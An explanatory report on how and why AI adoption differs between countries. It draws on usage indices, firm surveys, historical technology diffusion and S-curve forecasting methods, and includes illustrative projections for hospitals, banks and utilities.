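Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes an index that comes closer to measuring intensity of use. It divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population. In the company's Economic Index report of September 2025, Singapore scored 4.6, meaning that its share of use was 4.6 times its share of people that age. The United States scored 3.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2.

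Claude use varies much more between countries than AI use does in Microsoft's figures. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% more Claude use per working-age person. By that relationship, a country with ten times the income per person would have about five times the Claude use per working-age person. Part of the reason for the wider gap is that Microsoft counts how many people use AI, while Anthropic's index also rises when each person uses Claude more. If people in rich countries are both more likely to use AI and use it more heavily, the two differences multiply in Anthropic's index.

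However, the index covers only Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China or Russia and whose users are disproportionately programmers. In the 2025 report, coding made up more than half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. A low score may therefore mean that people in a country use little AI, or that they prefer ChatGPT or DeepSeek.

*Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, a 2025 World Bank working paper by Yan Liu, Jingyun Huang and He Wang, estimates from website traffic the share of internet users who used ChatGPT. It was 24% in high-income countries, 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Because these are shares of people already online, a lack of internet access can't explain the drop. The upper-middle-income figure is artificially low because that group includes China, where ChatGPT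 isn't available, but nothing similar explains the low-income figure.

That last figure is the most useful correction to the Microsoft table, because the "Global South" average combines countries as different as Brazil and Burundi. The ratio between North and South can be 1.8 even when the ratio between the richest and poorest countries is above 30.

### Counting firms

Statistical offices in rich countries survey firms about whether they use AI, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, combines the results. In the OECD data, the share of firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025. About half of large firms used AI in 2025, compared with about one in six small ones. The surveys leave out the smallest businesses, which employ a large share of workers in poor countries, and most poor countries don't run these surveys.

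Eurostat surveys both people and firms in the same countries, so we can compare AI use in the two groups. In 2025, about 48% of Danes and 18% of Romanians had used generative AI, a ratio of 2.7. Among firms with ten or more employees, 42% in Denmark and 5% in Romania used AI, a ratio of eight. The two surveys define AI slightly differently, but not by enough to explain why the ratio is three times as large for firms.

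Denmark and Romania are a hand-picked pair near the two ends of the European range. The contrast between them is more striking because both belong to a single market with the same rules and much the same software. Romanians can open a chatbot as easily as Danes can, and many do, but few Romanian firms have built AI into their work. Kenny and Yang found the same split in older technologies.

The *World Development Report 2026* finds that complex uses of AI spread less evenly, which fits this pattern. A company can let staff draft emails with a chatbot right away, but to forecast its stock or inspect its pipes with AI, it needs clean data, someone who can connect the systems and a manager who knows what to ask for. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists management among the constraints on adoption.

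### Access, language and the kind of work people do

Lack of internet access accounts for part of the gap in Microsoft's figures. About 90% of people in the North are online, compared with 66% in the South. Dividing the user shares for early 2026 by these figures gives 30.5% of people online in the North and 23.4% in the South, which cuts the ratio from 1.79 to 1.30. However, Microsoft uses internet access to build its estimates, so part of this drop results from how the estimates were made. The other complements it lists are electricity, which reaches 98% of people in the North and 89% in the South, and basic digital skills, at 70% and 48%. The electricity figures count people with a connection at home, even if the power often fails.

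Language also seems to affect AI use. Twelve of the fifteen economies where the user share grew fastest after the first half of 2025 are in Asia, led by South Korea (43%), Thailand (36%) and Japan (34%). Microsoft credits AI models' better performance in Asian languages. On a standard test of general knowledge, the gap between English and Japanese scores shrank from 20 points with GPT-3.5 to 9 with GPT-4o, and South Korean use jumped after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. The timing fits Microsoft's explanation, but Japan was also introducing national AI policies, and better models should attract new users in any language. If Microsoft is right, part of today's gap will close without any action by the lagging countries, though sooner for speakers of Korean or Thai than for speakers of languages with little written text to train on.

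Countries also differ in *AI exposure*, the share of their jobs or tasks that AI could in principle do or assist. Economists usually estimate it by scoring each occupation for how well its tasks match what AI can do, then weighting the scores by how many people hold each job. The International Monetary Fund's *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga and colleagues, 2024) put exposure at 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. Exposure is higher in rich countries because more of their workers are clerks, lawyers and analysts, and fewer are farmers and street traders.

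Exposure is an attractive predictor because it is available for countries that have no usage data and gives some indication of how high use could go. A crude test is to assume that use is proportional to exposure and see how much of each gap in use remains unexplained.

| Comparison | Ratio that exposure predicts | Observed ratio | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| North and South, people using generative AI (Microsoft) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
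| High-income and lower-middle-income, internet users on ChatGPT (Liu and colleagues) | 1.5 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| High-income and low-income, internet users on ChatGPT (Liu and colleagues) | 2.3 | 34 | 15 |

These figures are rough because the country groups don't match exactly, but they show that the share of the gap that exposure explains depends on how use is measured. Exposure accounts for most of the gap in Microsoft's estimate but rather little of the gap in web traffic, especially at the bottom.

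The effects of exposure and internet access also can't be added together, because they overlap. For example, a farmer without a connection counts towards both. Adding them would therefore predict a North–South ratio of about 2, which is higher than Microsoft observes.

Exposure has another weakness as a predictor for poor countries, because the IMF's method gives an occupation the same score everywhere. An accountant who works on paper in a small town scores the same as one in London whose records are all in the cloud. These scores probably overstate how much AI people in poor countries could use now, which would explain why the prediction is least accurate there. The scores also follow income closely, so a good fit between exposure and adoption may only reflect the link between adoption and wealth.

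### From national figures to hospitals, banks and water companies

None of these measures tracks AI use within critical sectors. The Mater hospital's fracture detector isn't generative AI, so it falls outside Microsoft's definition. Penda's clinicians used GPT-4 through their own records system, so a count of people visiting AI products could easily miss them. Utilities typically employ around one worker in a hundred, so the national user share would hardly change if every electricity and water company in a country handed its control room to AI agents or banned AI altogether.

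National figures are most informative about the shallowest depth of use, in which staff consult a chatbot on their own initiative. The British family doctors who took up AI unprompted presumably used the same tools as everyone else. Where a third of adults use chatbots, some nurses, loan officers and grid engineers very probably use them at work, whatever the official policy. A high national user share is weak evidence that AI is built into decisions or acts without approval. Deep use depends on procurement, regulation and data systems, and widespread chatbot use in the United Arab Emirates is little guide to any of those.

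Exposure explains even less of the difference in AI use between countries within a single sector than it does across whole economies. Much of the difference in national exposure comes from how many people work in offices and how many on farms. Hospitals employ doctors, nurses and clerks in every country, so if exposure were all that mattered, they would adopt AI to a similar degree everywhere. The remaining differences between hospitals must come mostly from money, records, power supply, skills and rules.

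For a forecaster with only general data, the firm surveys are the better starting point, since hospitals, banks and utilities are organisations that produce a service. The gap between countries is much wider in those surveys than among chatbot users, so Microsoft's factor of 1.8 probably understates how far hospitals in the Global South trail those in the Global North in built-in uses of AI. There is also a strong reason to adjust the survey-based estimate back down, because banks and utilities tend to be large, large firms adopt AI much sooner than small ones, and governments or donors can buy a system for a whole country at once.

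Countries may also differ in the kind of AI they use. The World Bank thinks developing economies have most to gain from "small AI", meaning affordable, single-task tools that suit local languages and needs. A country that takes this advice might screen every chest X-ray with AI and still rank near the bottom of Microsoft's table. It would also have very little advanced AI in its hospitals.

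## Whether AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies

ChatGPT is four years old, which is too short a record to show how wide the gaps in AI use will be in 2035 or 2045. Forecasters who want to look that far ahead have to borrow from older technologies. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, like steam power, electricity and the internet.
2. Such technologies now reach almost every country within a few years.
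3. How much a country then uses one depends on complements such as power, connectivity, data, skills and institutions.
4. Poorer countries have fewer of those complements.
5. So AI will arrive nearly everywhere soon, but poorer countries will use it much less for a long time.

The World Bank press release *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) suggests that countries can avoid repeating the pattern of earlier technologies. According to it, AI could pack a century of development into a decade if governments quickly close their gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions. Others dispute the premises of the comparison with earlier technologies, some because they expect smaller gaps between countries than history suggests and some because they expect larger ones.

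### Does AI belong with steam and electricity?

The World Bank calls a technology general-purpose if it affects the whole economy, keeps improving and leads people to invent other things around it. AI meets all three conditions. It can also do some of the thinking, which steam engines and telephones couldn't. If that difference affects how a technology spreads, then past general-purpose technologies are the wrong *reference class*, meaning the set of past cases on which to base a forecast.

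The best-known defence of comparing AI to earlier technologies is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, objects that they don't show why gradual effects would make AI continuous with past technologies, since a transformation can be slow and still be unlike any before it.

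The criticism of the label "normal technology" is fair, but a forecast of adoption doesn't need the label. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restate their thesis as a claim about causes. They argue that many steps separate a better model from any effect on society, and that a better model doesn't remove the many limits that lie outside the AI itself. If they are right, a clinic without a reliable internet connection will be slow to use AI however unusual the technology is. The comparison with electricity then depends mostly on the claim about complements, such as internet access.

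The argument from history applies only to general-purpose AI. In the historical data, single-purpose tools like the Mater hospital's fracture detector most resemble medical techniques such as kidney transplants, which non-Western countries have used fairly intensively.

### What quick arrival is worth

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, more than 70% of its traffic came from the United States. Within six months, middle-income countries accounted for half of the traffic, according to the World Bank. Clinicians at Penda Health in Nairobi had GPT-4 in their records system about a year after the model's release. These lags are very short by historical standards.

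Narayanan and Kapoor think people read too much into figures like those in a popular chart, which shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Netflix or Facebook. They point out that Netflix began with a small catalogue and a subscription fee, that a social network is of little use until a person's friends join, and that two months is too short for people to reorganise their work around a new tool. They care about how many people use a capability, for how long and for what.

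*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan for the World Bank, divides the spread of a technology into four stages: inventing a method, turning it into a product, early use by individuals, and adaptation by organisations and laws. In the slides' software example, language models are the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters make simple apps with it, and full adaptation would mean extremely personalised software. With chatbots, a new product can reach users almost instantly, but the later stages still take time.

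All of this is consistent with the premise that AI arrives quickly, because it concerns what happens after arrival, where the argument from history already expects the gaps to be. One example, however, suggests that intensity of use can also rise quickly. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began switching to them automatically, so that users no longer had to pick them from a menu.

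A bigger reason to doubt that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies is that the best models keep changing, so countries have to keep adopting new ones. A clinic that uses a model over the internet can get the next one as soon as its supplier switches, but a clinic that runs a downloaded model has to replace it itself. Two countries could both adopt AI in 2024 and by 2030 be using models released several years apart.

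### Can AI make up for missing complements?

The historical gap in use is usually explained by poorer countries lacking things a technology needs. The best objection to applying this explanation to AI is that AI needs less new equipment than electricity did and may supply some of the other things it needs itself.

Much of the equipment is already in place. In Ghana, a maths tutor called Rori works by text message on basic phones. The World Bank reports that two half-hour sessions a week for eight months gave pupils nearly an extra year's learning for about $5 per pupil. Nuru, an app that can run offline, was better than agricultural advisers at diagnosing diseased leaves.

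But Rori and Nuru give information to a person, who then acts on it. A water company that wants AI to control its pumps needs sensors and remote controls on them, which the phone network doesn't provide. AI that gives advice can also be limited by poor infrastructure and low literacy. In 2024, 32% of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lacked regular electricity and 68% lacked consistent internet access, and 89% of the region's ten-year-olds couldn't read and understand a simple text. Voice calls get around the reading problem but not the lack of electricity or internet access.

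AI could also reduce the shortage of know-how that Comin blames for the shallow use of earlier technologies, by explaining itself in plain language and doing part of the skilled work. If Comin is right, this is the strongest reason to expect AI to follow a different pattern.

So far the evidence is mixed. Lack of knowledge still keeps companies from adopting AI, even though a chatbot could answer many of their questions. The people who need AI most are also the least able to notice its mistakes. In Nigeria, a medical tool recommended far too many laboratory tests because it was trained on data from rich countries, where more testing is normal. An experienced doctor in Lagos would notice the error, but a new health worker might not.

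A field experiment at Boston Consulting Group found something similar among well-trained people. Consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's abilities and substantially worse work on tasks outside them. Today's models can do many of the tasks that GPT-4 could not, but users still have to know when to distrust them.

### The rapid-diffusion position

The boldest claim is that AI will help to deploy itself. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call this the "rapid diffusion" position in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. Its supporters expect highly capable systems to adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and remove obstacles to their own deployment. Competition between firms and between countries would add pressure to adopt them. On this view, the slow spread of electricity is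 a poor guide, because people had to redesign factories before electric power paid off, whereas an AI agent might plan such changes itself.

Supporters of the opposing "slow diffusion" position argue that regulatory approval, legal liability, reorganisation and infrastructure will delay adoption however capable AI becomes. The two sides could agree about what AI can do and still disagree about whether these factors will delay its adoption.

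How much self-installation would help a country depends on which step is delaying adoption. In this invented example, three hospitals want to bring the same diagnostic system into routine use, and each completes the steps one after another. AI agents make connecting the system and cleaning the data ten times faster but don't speed up anything else.

| Hospital | Technical work | Trial, contracts, training | Waiting for reliable power | Total without agents | Total with agents |
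|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well equipped | 12 months | 24 | 0 | 36 | 25 |
| Short of engineers | 36 months | 24 | 0 | 60 | 28 |
| Short of power | 12 months | 24 | 24 | 60 | 49 |

Without agents, the hospital that lacked engineers and the one that lacked power are each two years behind the well-equipped hospital. Agents reduce the gap to less than three months for the hospital that lacked engineers but don't change it for the one that lacked power. If a share *s* of a project's time is spent on work that agents do *k* times faster, the project takes 1 − s + s/k of its original time. For the well-equipped hospital *s* is a third, so even infinitely fast agents would shorten its project by only a third.

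Rapid diffusion therefore looks plausible for a bank in a middle-income country with good power and too few programmers, but much less so for a rural clinic. Supporters would reply that sufficiently capable systems could also speed up trials, contracts and power projects. They might, but clinical trials would still need time to show whether patients get better or worse.

### Cheap, small and open models

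The price of processing a million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) with a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell from around $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 in late 2024, according to the World Bank. Almost any health ministry can afford the 2024 price, but the best models available at any given time cost much more.

The World Bank recommends "small AI", which includes single-task tools and models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and adapt the models. Together, small AI and open-weight models let a country use AI without a fast connection or a contract with a foreign supplier. Developers have already built on open-weight models to serve speakers of Latin American and Southeast Asian languages.

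Open models should narrow the gap in the use of AI generally, but they may do little for the gap in *advanced* AI, since a country that relies on them will usually be behind the best models. That lag matters less for some jobs, such as recognising leaf diseases, which an app from 2024 can still do. The World Bank is more worried about fraud detection and cyberdefence, where attackers keep getting better tools, and it warns that countries relying on open models may have to replace them repeatedly.

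The supply of open models could also shrink. The World Bank, using data from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, gives the share of newly released "notable" models that were open:

| Year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share open | 56% | 53% | 45% | 50% | 39% | 40% |

The Bank calls the decline steady, which is a slight overstatement because the share rose in 2023 and barely changed in 2025. The count also includes models that a private bank could not use because their licences forbid commercial use. Nor does the share measure quality, which matters because one excellent open model a year would help most countries more than twenty poor ones.

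Companies tend to open their technology when they expect to earn more in related markets than they lose in the one they open, and those expectations can change. Meta, which released several strong open models, paused work on its most powerful one and launched its more recent Muse Spark as a proprietary model. Models already released under open licences will stay open, but they will become outdated.

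### Who gets access to the best models

A few companies and governments control the best AI models and the chips that run them, so they can delay a country's adoption of AI regardless of its own complements, such as skills and infrastructure. Tractors, one of the technologies in the historical data, could not be switched off from abroad.

Andersson Lipcsey (2024), in *AI Diffusion to Low-Middle Income Countries*, studied sixteen lower-middle-income countries and found that AI was spreading to them through trade, research partnerships and links between firms. Their gap with four European countries was large but narrowing. Andersson Lipcsey expects China to be the main source of AI through trade, while the United States matters more for research and knowledge. The study measures these channels rather than the use of AI, and it excludes low-income countries for lack of data. Still, it suggests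 that many countries will depend heavily on two competing suppliers.

That contest already extends to cloud computing. Chinese companies had been able to use advanced American-designed chips in overseas data centres without importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

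The rule doesn't restrict a Kenyan hospital's use of an American model, but it could affect the hospital indirectly. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. One of their developers, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times (November 2026). Countries that download Chinese models would then wait longer for new ones. A rule like this also undermines the assumption that a country without data centres can always rent computing power abroad. The World Bank reports that sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people and 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, or about a thirtieth of the average capacity per person.

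Companies restrict access too. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was available only to selected users when it topped the ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, in October 2026. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal.

Giving selected users early access to a model probably widens the gap between countries, because those users are more likely to be large organisations in rich countries. Keeping a model inside the company that made it would shut out hospitals in Denmark as well as in Malawi. That would widen the gap between the developer and everyone else, but it might narrow the gap between Denmark and Malawi.

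The World Bank warns against overstating geopolitics, because many countries have more pressing constraints at home. This is convincing for a clinic without reliable power, which wouldn't be using the best model anyway, but less so for a well-run bank or grid operator in a middle-income country, which may lack only permission to use it. Limits on access to models, and on the ability to adapt them, are therefore likely to matter most to the organisations closest to catching up. Developing countries that can't adapt models fear a new form of digital colonialism, according to *An Open Door*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

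### Why safety-critical uses may spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which applies directly to utilities, finance and health. According to the British magazine Prospect, their reasons are that systems that look good in development often fail in hospitals, and that the world is full of unusual situations, which is why self-driving cars have taken much longer than their makers expected.

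One hospital example is software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, whose records system covers more than half of American patients, included a sepsis model in its software. Researchers tested it using only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment, and found it no more accurate than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The model may have been relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests and drugs they ordered, in which case its alerts would be of little use to them.

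The case supports the claim that such systems need slow, careful testing, but it is weaker evidence that they spread slowly. The tool was already widely used when the researchers published their result, partly because it came with software that hospitals had already bought.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite American Medical Association surveys of doctors. A majority said they used AI, but many meant tasks like transcribing notes. Only about 12% used it to help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. These figures predate the current generation of models. Narayanan and Kapoor credit several overlapping safeguards with preventing reckless use, including malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation.

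Those safeguards are themselves complements, and they are weaker in many poorer countries. But weak regulators may speed up adoption, unlike weak power supplies, which slow it. A country with few radiologists and no effective device regulator has more reason and more freedom to let software read X-rays on its own, which could be a good decision if the benefits are large. Some poorer countries may therefore use AI in health more *deeply* than the argument from history suggests, even if that argument is right about how widely they will use it.

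The guide says that the limits on AI are outside AI systems "and should be", and calls the thesis both a prescription and a prediction. A forecaster needs to separate the two, because governments may not follow the prescription.

### Do the agents of 2026 weaken this case?

In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison 2026). He added that, about two months after that change, the agents were already disrupting how programmers normally work.

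In software, better models removed a good part of the barrier to adoption. This is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote in 2025 that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. But software is unusually easy for agents, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works and usually undo a mistake, and no regulator has to approve most changes. Agents would have none of these advantages in running a power grid or treating a patient.

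Finance is somewhere in between, since much of its work is digital but its mistakes can be expensive and hard to reverse. Most of the British firms in the Bank of England's survey had deployed agents, but very few gave them high autonomy. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this, but it would also be expected in the first year or two of a fast transition, so the survey doesn't yet show whether AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies.

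In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He also says that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. The 2025 guide acknowledged in a footnote that recursive self-improvement made the thesis more likely to be wrong, while the 2026 talk includes this exception in the main claim.

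The agents weaken the case for expecting slow spread in office work and software, including the office work inside hospitals, banks and utilities, but much less so for decisions that can injure people or cut off a service. They also make skills a less important bottleneck relative to power, testing and legal responsibility, as in the example of the three hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a compromise between their view and the superintelligence view can easily be incoherent, and that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. This is a reason for forecasters to make a separate forecast for each view and give each a probability, rather than average the two into a prediction of medium speed.

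### Observations that would tell the views apart

Sarma and colleagues think the dispute over diffusion may be hard to settle gradually, because each side can explain the current data. Fast uptake fits rapid diffusion. The lack of large economic effects so far fits slow diffusion, but it also fits the early years of a technology that later transforms the economy, as electricity did. The most useful observations are therefore ones for which the two sides predict different things:

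- **A better model with everything else unchanged.** If a hospital chain or bank switches to a much stronger model and its staff soon use it far more, or let it decide more, then ability was the constraint. If little changes, the constraint was elsewhere. South Korea's jump in chatbot use after GPT-5 is a point for ability, though only for consumer use.
- **Autonomy in finance.** If the share of British firms giving agents high autonomy goes from 2% to well above 10% within two or three years, safety-critical work is changing faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If it stays in low single figures while agents improve greatly, their case gets stronger.
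- **Basic and advanced uses.** About 23% of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43% in the United States, and the World Bank finds a wider gap for advanced uses. The historical pattern implies that the gap in basic use will close first and the gap in advanced use will persist. If agents supply the missing skills, both should close at a similar pace.
- **Which places catch up.** Suppose places that lack engineers catch up while places that lack power don't. Then AI can replace some complements but not others, and forecasts should treat the two groups differently.
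- **The age of the best open model.** If the best open-weight models fall from months behind the best closed ones to years behind, access will have become a separate cause of uneven adoption. The clearest sign would be well-equipped banks in middle-income countries falling behind similar banks in rich ones.

Measured results are better evidence of whether AI helps than users' own reports. In a trial by the evaluation group METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are out of date, but the programmers' mistake about their own speed is a reason to be cautious about any survey that asks staff whether AI helps them.

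## Projecting adoption gaps from historical data

Forecasting the gap between two countries requires estimating when AI will arrive in each, how fast it will spread and at what level adoption will plateau. These estimates can come from older technologies, early usage figures, economic statistics or experts, and the sources often give different answers. A hypothetical example shows how much each estimate matters, and when.

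### A worked projection

Suppose hospitals in two countries are adopting the same AI system, and adoption follows the logistic curve, written here with its midpoint:

adoption = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, r the speed and m the midpoint year. The inputs below are illustrative assumptions, not estimates for real countries. Both countries have r = 0.4, so adoption takes about ten years to go from 12% to 88% of its ceiling. Country A has a ceiling of 90% and a midpoint of 2031, while Country B has a ceiling of 45% and a midpoint of 2036.

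| Year | A | B | Gap in points | Gap if B is only late | Gap if B only has a lower ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 36% | 4% | 32 | 29 | 18 |
| 2035 | 75% | 18% | 57 | 39 | 37 |
| 2040 | 88% | 37% | 50 | 13 | 44 |
| 2045 | 90% | 44% | 46 | 2 | 45 |

The last two columns each remove one difference between A and B. If B had A's ceiling but kept the five-year delay, the gap would be 39 points in 2035 and almost nothing by 2045. If B started when A did but still levelled off at 45%, the gap would keep growing until it reached 45 points.

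In 2035 the late version of B is at 36% and the version with the low ceiling is at 37%, so a survey that year wouldn't show whether the gap was temporary or permanent. But the late version is adding almost 9 points a year, while the other is adding 2.5. A lagging country's recent growth can therefore be more informative than the size of its gap.

### Borrowing the numbers from older technologies

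The simplest method is to assume that AI will take as long to arrive as some earlier technology did. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the internet's average lag of six years gives 2028, the personal computer's 14 years gives 2036 and electricity's 47 years gives 2069. People in most countries were using chatbots long before any of these dates, so the method is only useful for applications that have barely begun, such as agents that run a water plant without approval.

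Forecasters can also borrow ceilings from older technologies, and over 20 years ceilings matter more. The next table keeps A's ceiling and B's five-year delay from the example, but sets B's ceiling from the relative intensity of use that Comin and Mestieri or Fink and colleagues estimated for older technologies. This is crude, because intensity of use differs from the share of hospitals that have a tool.

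| Reference class | B's ceiling as a share of A's | B in 2045 | Gap in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, for a technology invented in 1983 | 24% | 21% | 69 points |
| Average of 31 technologies in developing countries | 44% | 39% | 51 points |
| Solar power | 81% | 71% | 19 points |

A forecaster could defend using any of these rows. Like software, solar panels are recent, cheap and easy to scale up, but installing them requires far less reorganisation than introducing AI into a hospital. The long-run trend covers many technologies, but it may have ended around 1990.

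Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses a reference class, basing its timeline for AI adoption on the spread of comparable technologies. Finding a comparable technology is difficult. In surveys of Americans, the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming found that people took up generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet, but that its early users closely resembled early PC users in education and occupation. PCs may therefore be a good guide to who adopts AI first but a poor guide to how fast it spreads. A forecaster can use different technologies to estimate when adoption starts, how fast it spreads and its final level.

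### Fitting a curve to early data

If a country already has some usage data, a forecaster can fit a curve to it and extend the curve forward. This assumes that the data reveal the curve's later shape, but early data fit many ceilings about equally well, as three versions of Country B show:

| Ceiling | Midpoint | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | mid-2034 | 0.8% | 1.7% | 3.5% | 25% |
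| 45% | 2036 | 0.8% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 44% |
| 90% | late 2037 | 0.8% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 85% |

The three paths are less than half a point apart in 2030, which is smaller than the error in most surveys, but 60 points apart in 2045.

Better surveys might not solve this. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) considered a curve that grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and only then slows down. Before that point, even unlimited perfect data contain no information about the ceiling. They also point out that early data come only from enthusiasts, and so don't capture later users who behave differently. This is a concern for poor countries, where Anthropic (2026) suggests that early users of its Claude models tend to be technical people with specific high-value uses, or students.

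Fitted S-curves also tend to put the ceiling too low. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of forecasting methods, they flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and noisy data make this worse. The review recommends favouring the fit with the highest ceiling. The bias should be worst for countries near the start of their curves. Fitting a separate curve to each country will therefore tend to put the ceiling about right for early adopters and too low for late ones, which overestimates the permanent gap between them.

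The choice of formula matters as well. The usual alternative to the logistic is the Gompertz curve,

adoption = K · e^(−B·e^(−Ct))

where B sets the curve's position in time and C its speed. Growth peaks at 37% of the ceiling instead of 50%, so the approach to the ceiling is longer. Suppose a country is at 10% in 2028 and 20% in 2030, and everyone agrees that its ceiling is 90%. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 62% in 2035, and a Gompertz curve reaches 50%.

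AI may not fit either shape well. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, fitted Gompertz curves to data on phones, PCs, electric cars and language models. The first three had the usual slow start, but language models grew very fast from the beginning. However, the language model data count the people who speak a language covered by at least one open conversational model, so one multilingual release can add hundreds of millions of speakers without adding any users.

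The speed of adoption is easier to estimate than its ceiling, but the estimate depends on the data series. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fits logistic curves to two series. Nine years of McKinsey surveys of firms give a speed of 0.25, and US job advertisements that mention AI give 0.13, with a midpoint in 2030. If these are yearly rates, adoption takes 16 and 31 years, respectively, to rise from 12% to 88% of the ceiling. For AI agents in the leading region, the paper assumes a speed of 0.85, or about five years.

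The ceiling can also move. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) describes a "low ceiling bias" in any single logistic curve, because new capabilities create uses that nobody counted before. It instead adds up three curves, one for older machine learning, one for generative AI and agents, and one for autonomous systems. This addresses the bias, but forecasters then have to guess a ceiling for each wave, including one that has hardly started. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, let the ceiling rise as related technologies develop. Their model is theoretical, but the idea suits poor countries, where better power and connectivity would raise the ceiling for AI.

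General chatbot use is already an example of a moving ceiling. Microsoft's *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) put use in the leading countries, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, at 59% of working-age people, so the ceiling there had to be at least that high. Both countries have since passed 59%.

### Closing a share of the gap each year

Another approach ignores the S-curve and models the gap directly, assuming that a lagging place closes a fixed share of its distance to the others in every period. Anthropic applied this to Claude use in American states. If u is a state's score on the company's usage index, where 1 means use exactly in proportion to population, then

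ln u(now) = β · ln u(three months ago)

A β of 1 means the gaps never close, and a lower β means they close faster. A gap halves in ln(0.5)/ln(β) quarters. Anthropic used a β of 0.99 as a benchmark for economically important twentieth-century technologies, which means a gap halves in about 17 years.

Anthropic's simplest estimate of β for August to November 2025 was 0.77, which would halve the gaps between states in eight months. That estimate is probably too low because of noise. If a state scored unusually low in August partly by chance, its November score would probably be closer to the average even if nothing had changed, and this looks like catching up. To remove the effect of chance, Anthropic predicted each state's August score from its mix of jobs. This gave two estimates, 0.86 and 0.89, which imply that closing 90% of the gap would take four to five years. Only one of them was statistically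 distinguishable from no catch-up, and only at a lenient threshold. Anthropic's headline forecast was that states would reach equal use in two to five years.

Two months later, with three more months of data, Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) almost doubled the forecast, to five to nine years.

Neither report showed lower-use countries catching up. The first found the gaps between countries stable, and the second found use slightly more concentrated, with the top 20 countries' share of population-adjusted use rising from 45% to 48%. It is reasonable to expect states to end up at about the same level because they share a language, a currency and a legal system. Countries may settle at different levels, in which case the equation needs a separate target for each one.

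Suppose a country is at 25% of the leader's adoption level and closes a tenth of the remaining log gap to its target each year. If its target is the leader's level, it will reach 62% of that level in ten years. If its target is half the leader's level, it will reach only 39% of the leader's level. The difference comes entirely from the assumed target, which is in effect a ceiling on adoption.

### Predicting use from jobs and readiness

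Countries without data on AI use still have statistics on jobs, income and infrastructure. Forecasters can estimate how these statistics relate to AI use in countries that have both, then use that relationship to predict AI use in the rest. They have to assume that the relationship is the same in countries without usage data and that it won't change as AI spreads.

Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, calculated AI exposure scores for 141 countries, ranging from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. A score 0.10 higher goes with about 12 times as much Claude use per working-age person and a rate about 20 points higher on Microsoft's measure of generative AI use. Exposure alone explains 61% of the variation between countries in Microsoft's data and 77% in Anthropic's.

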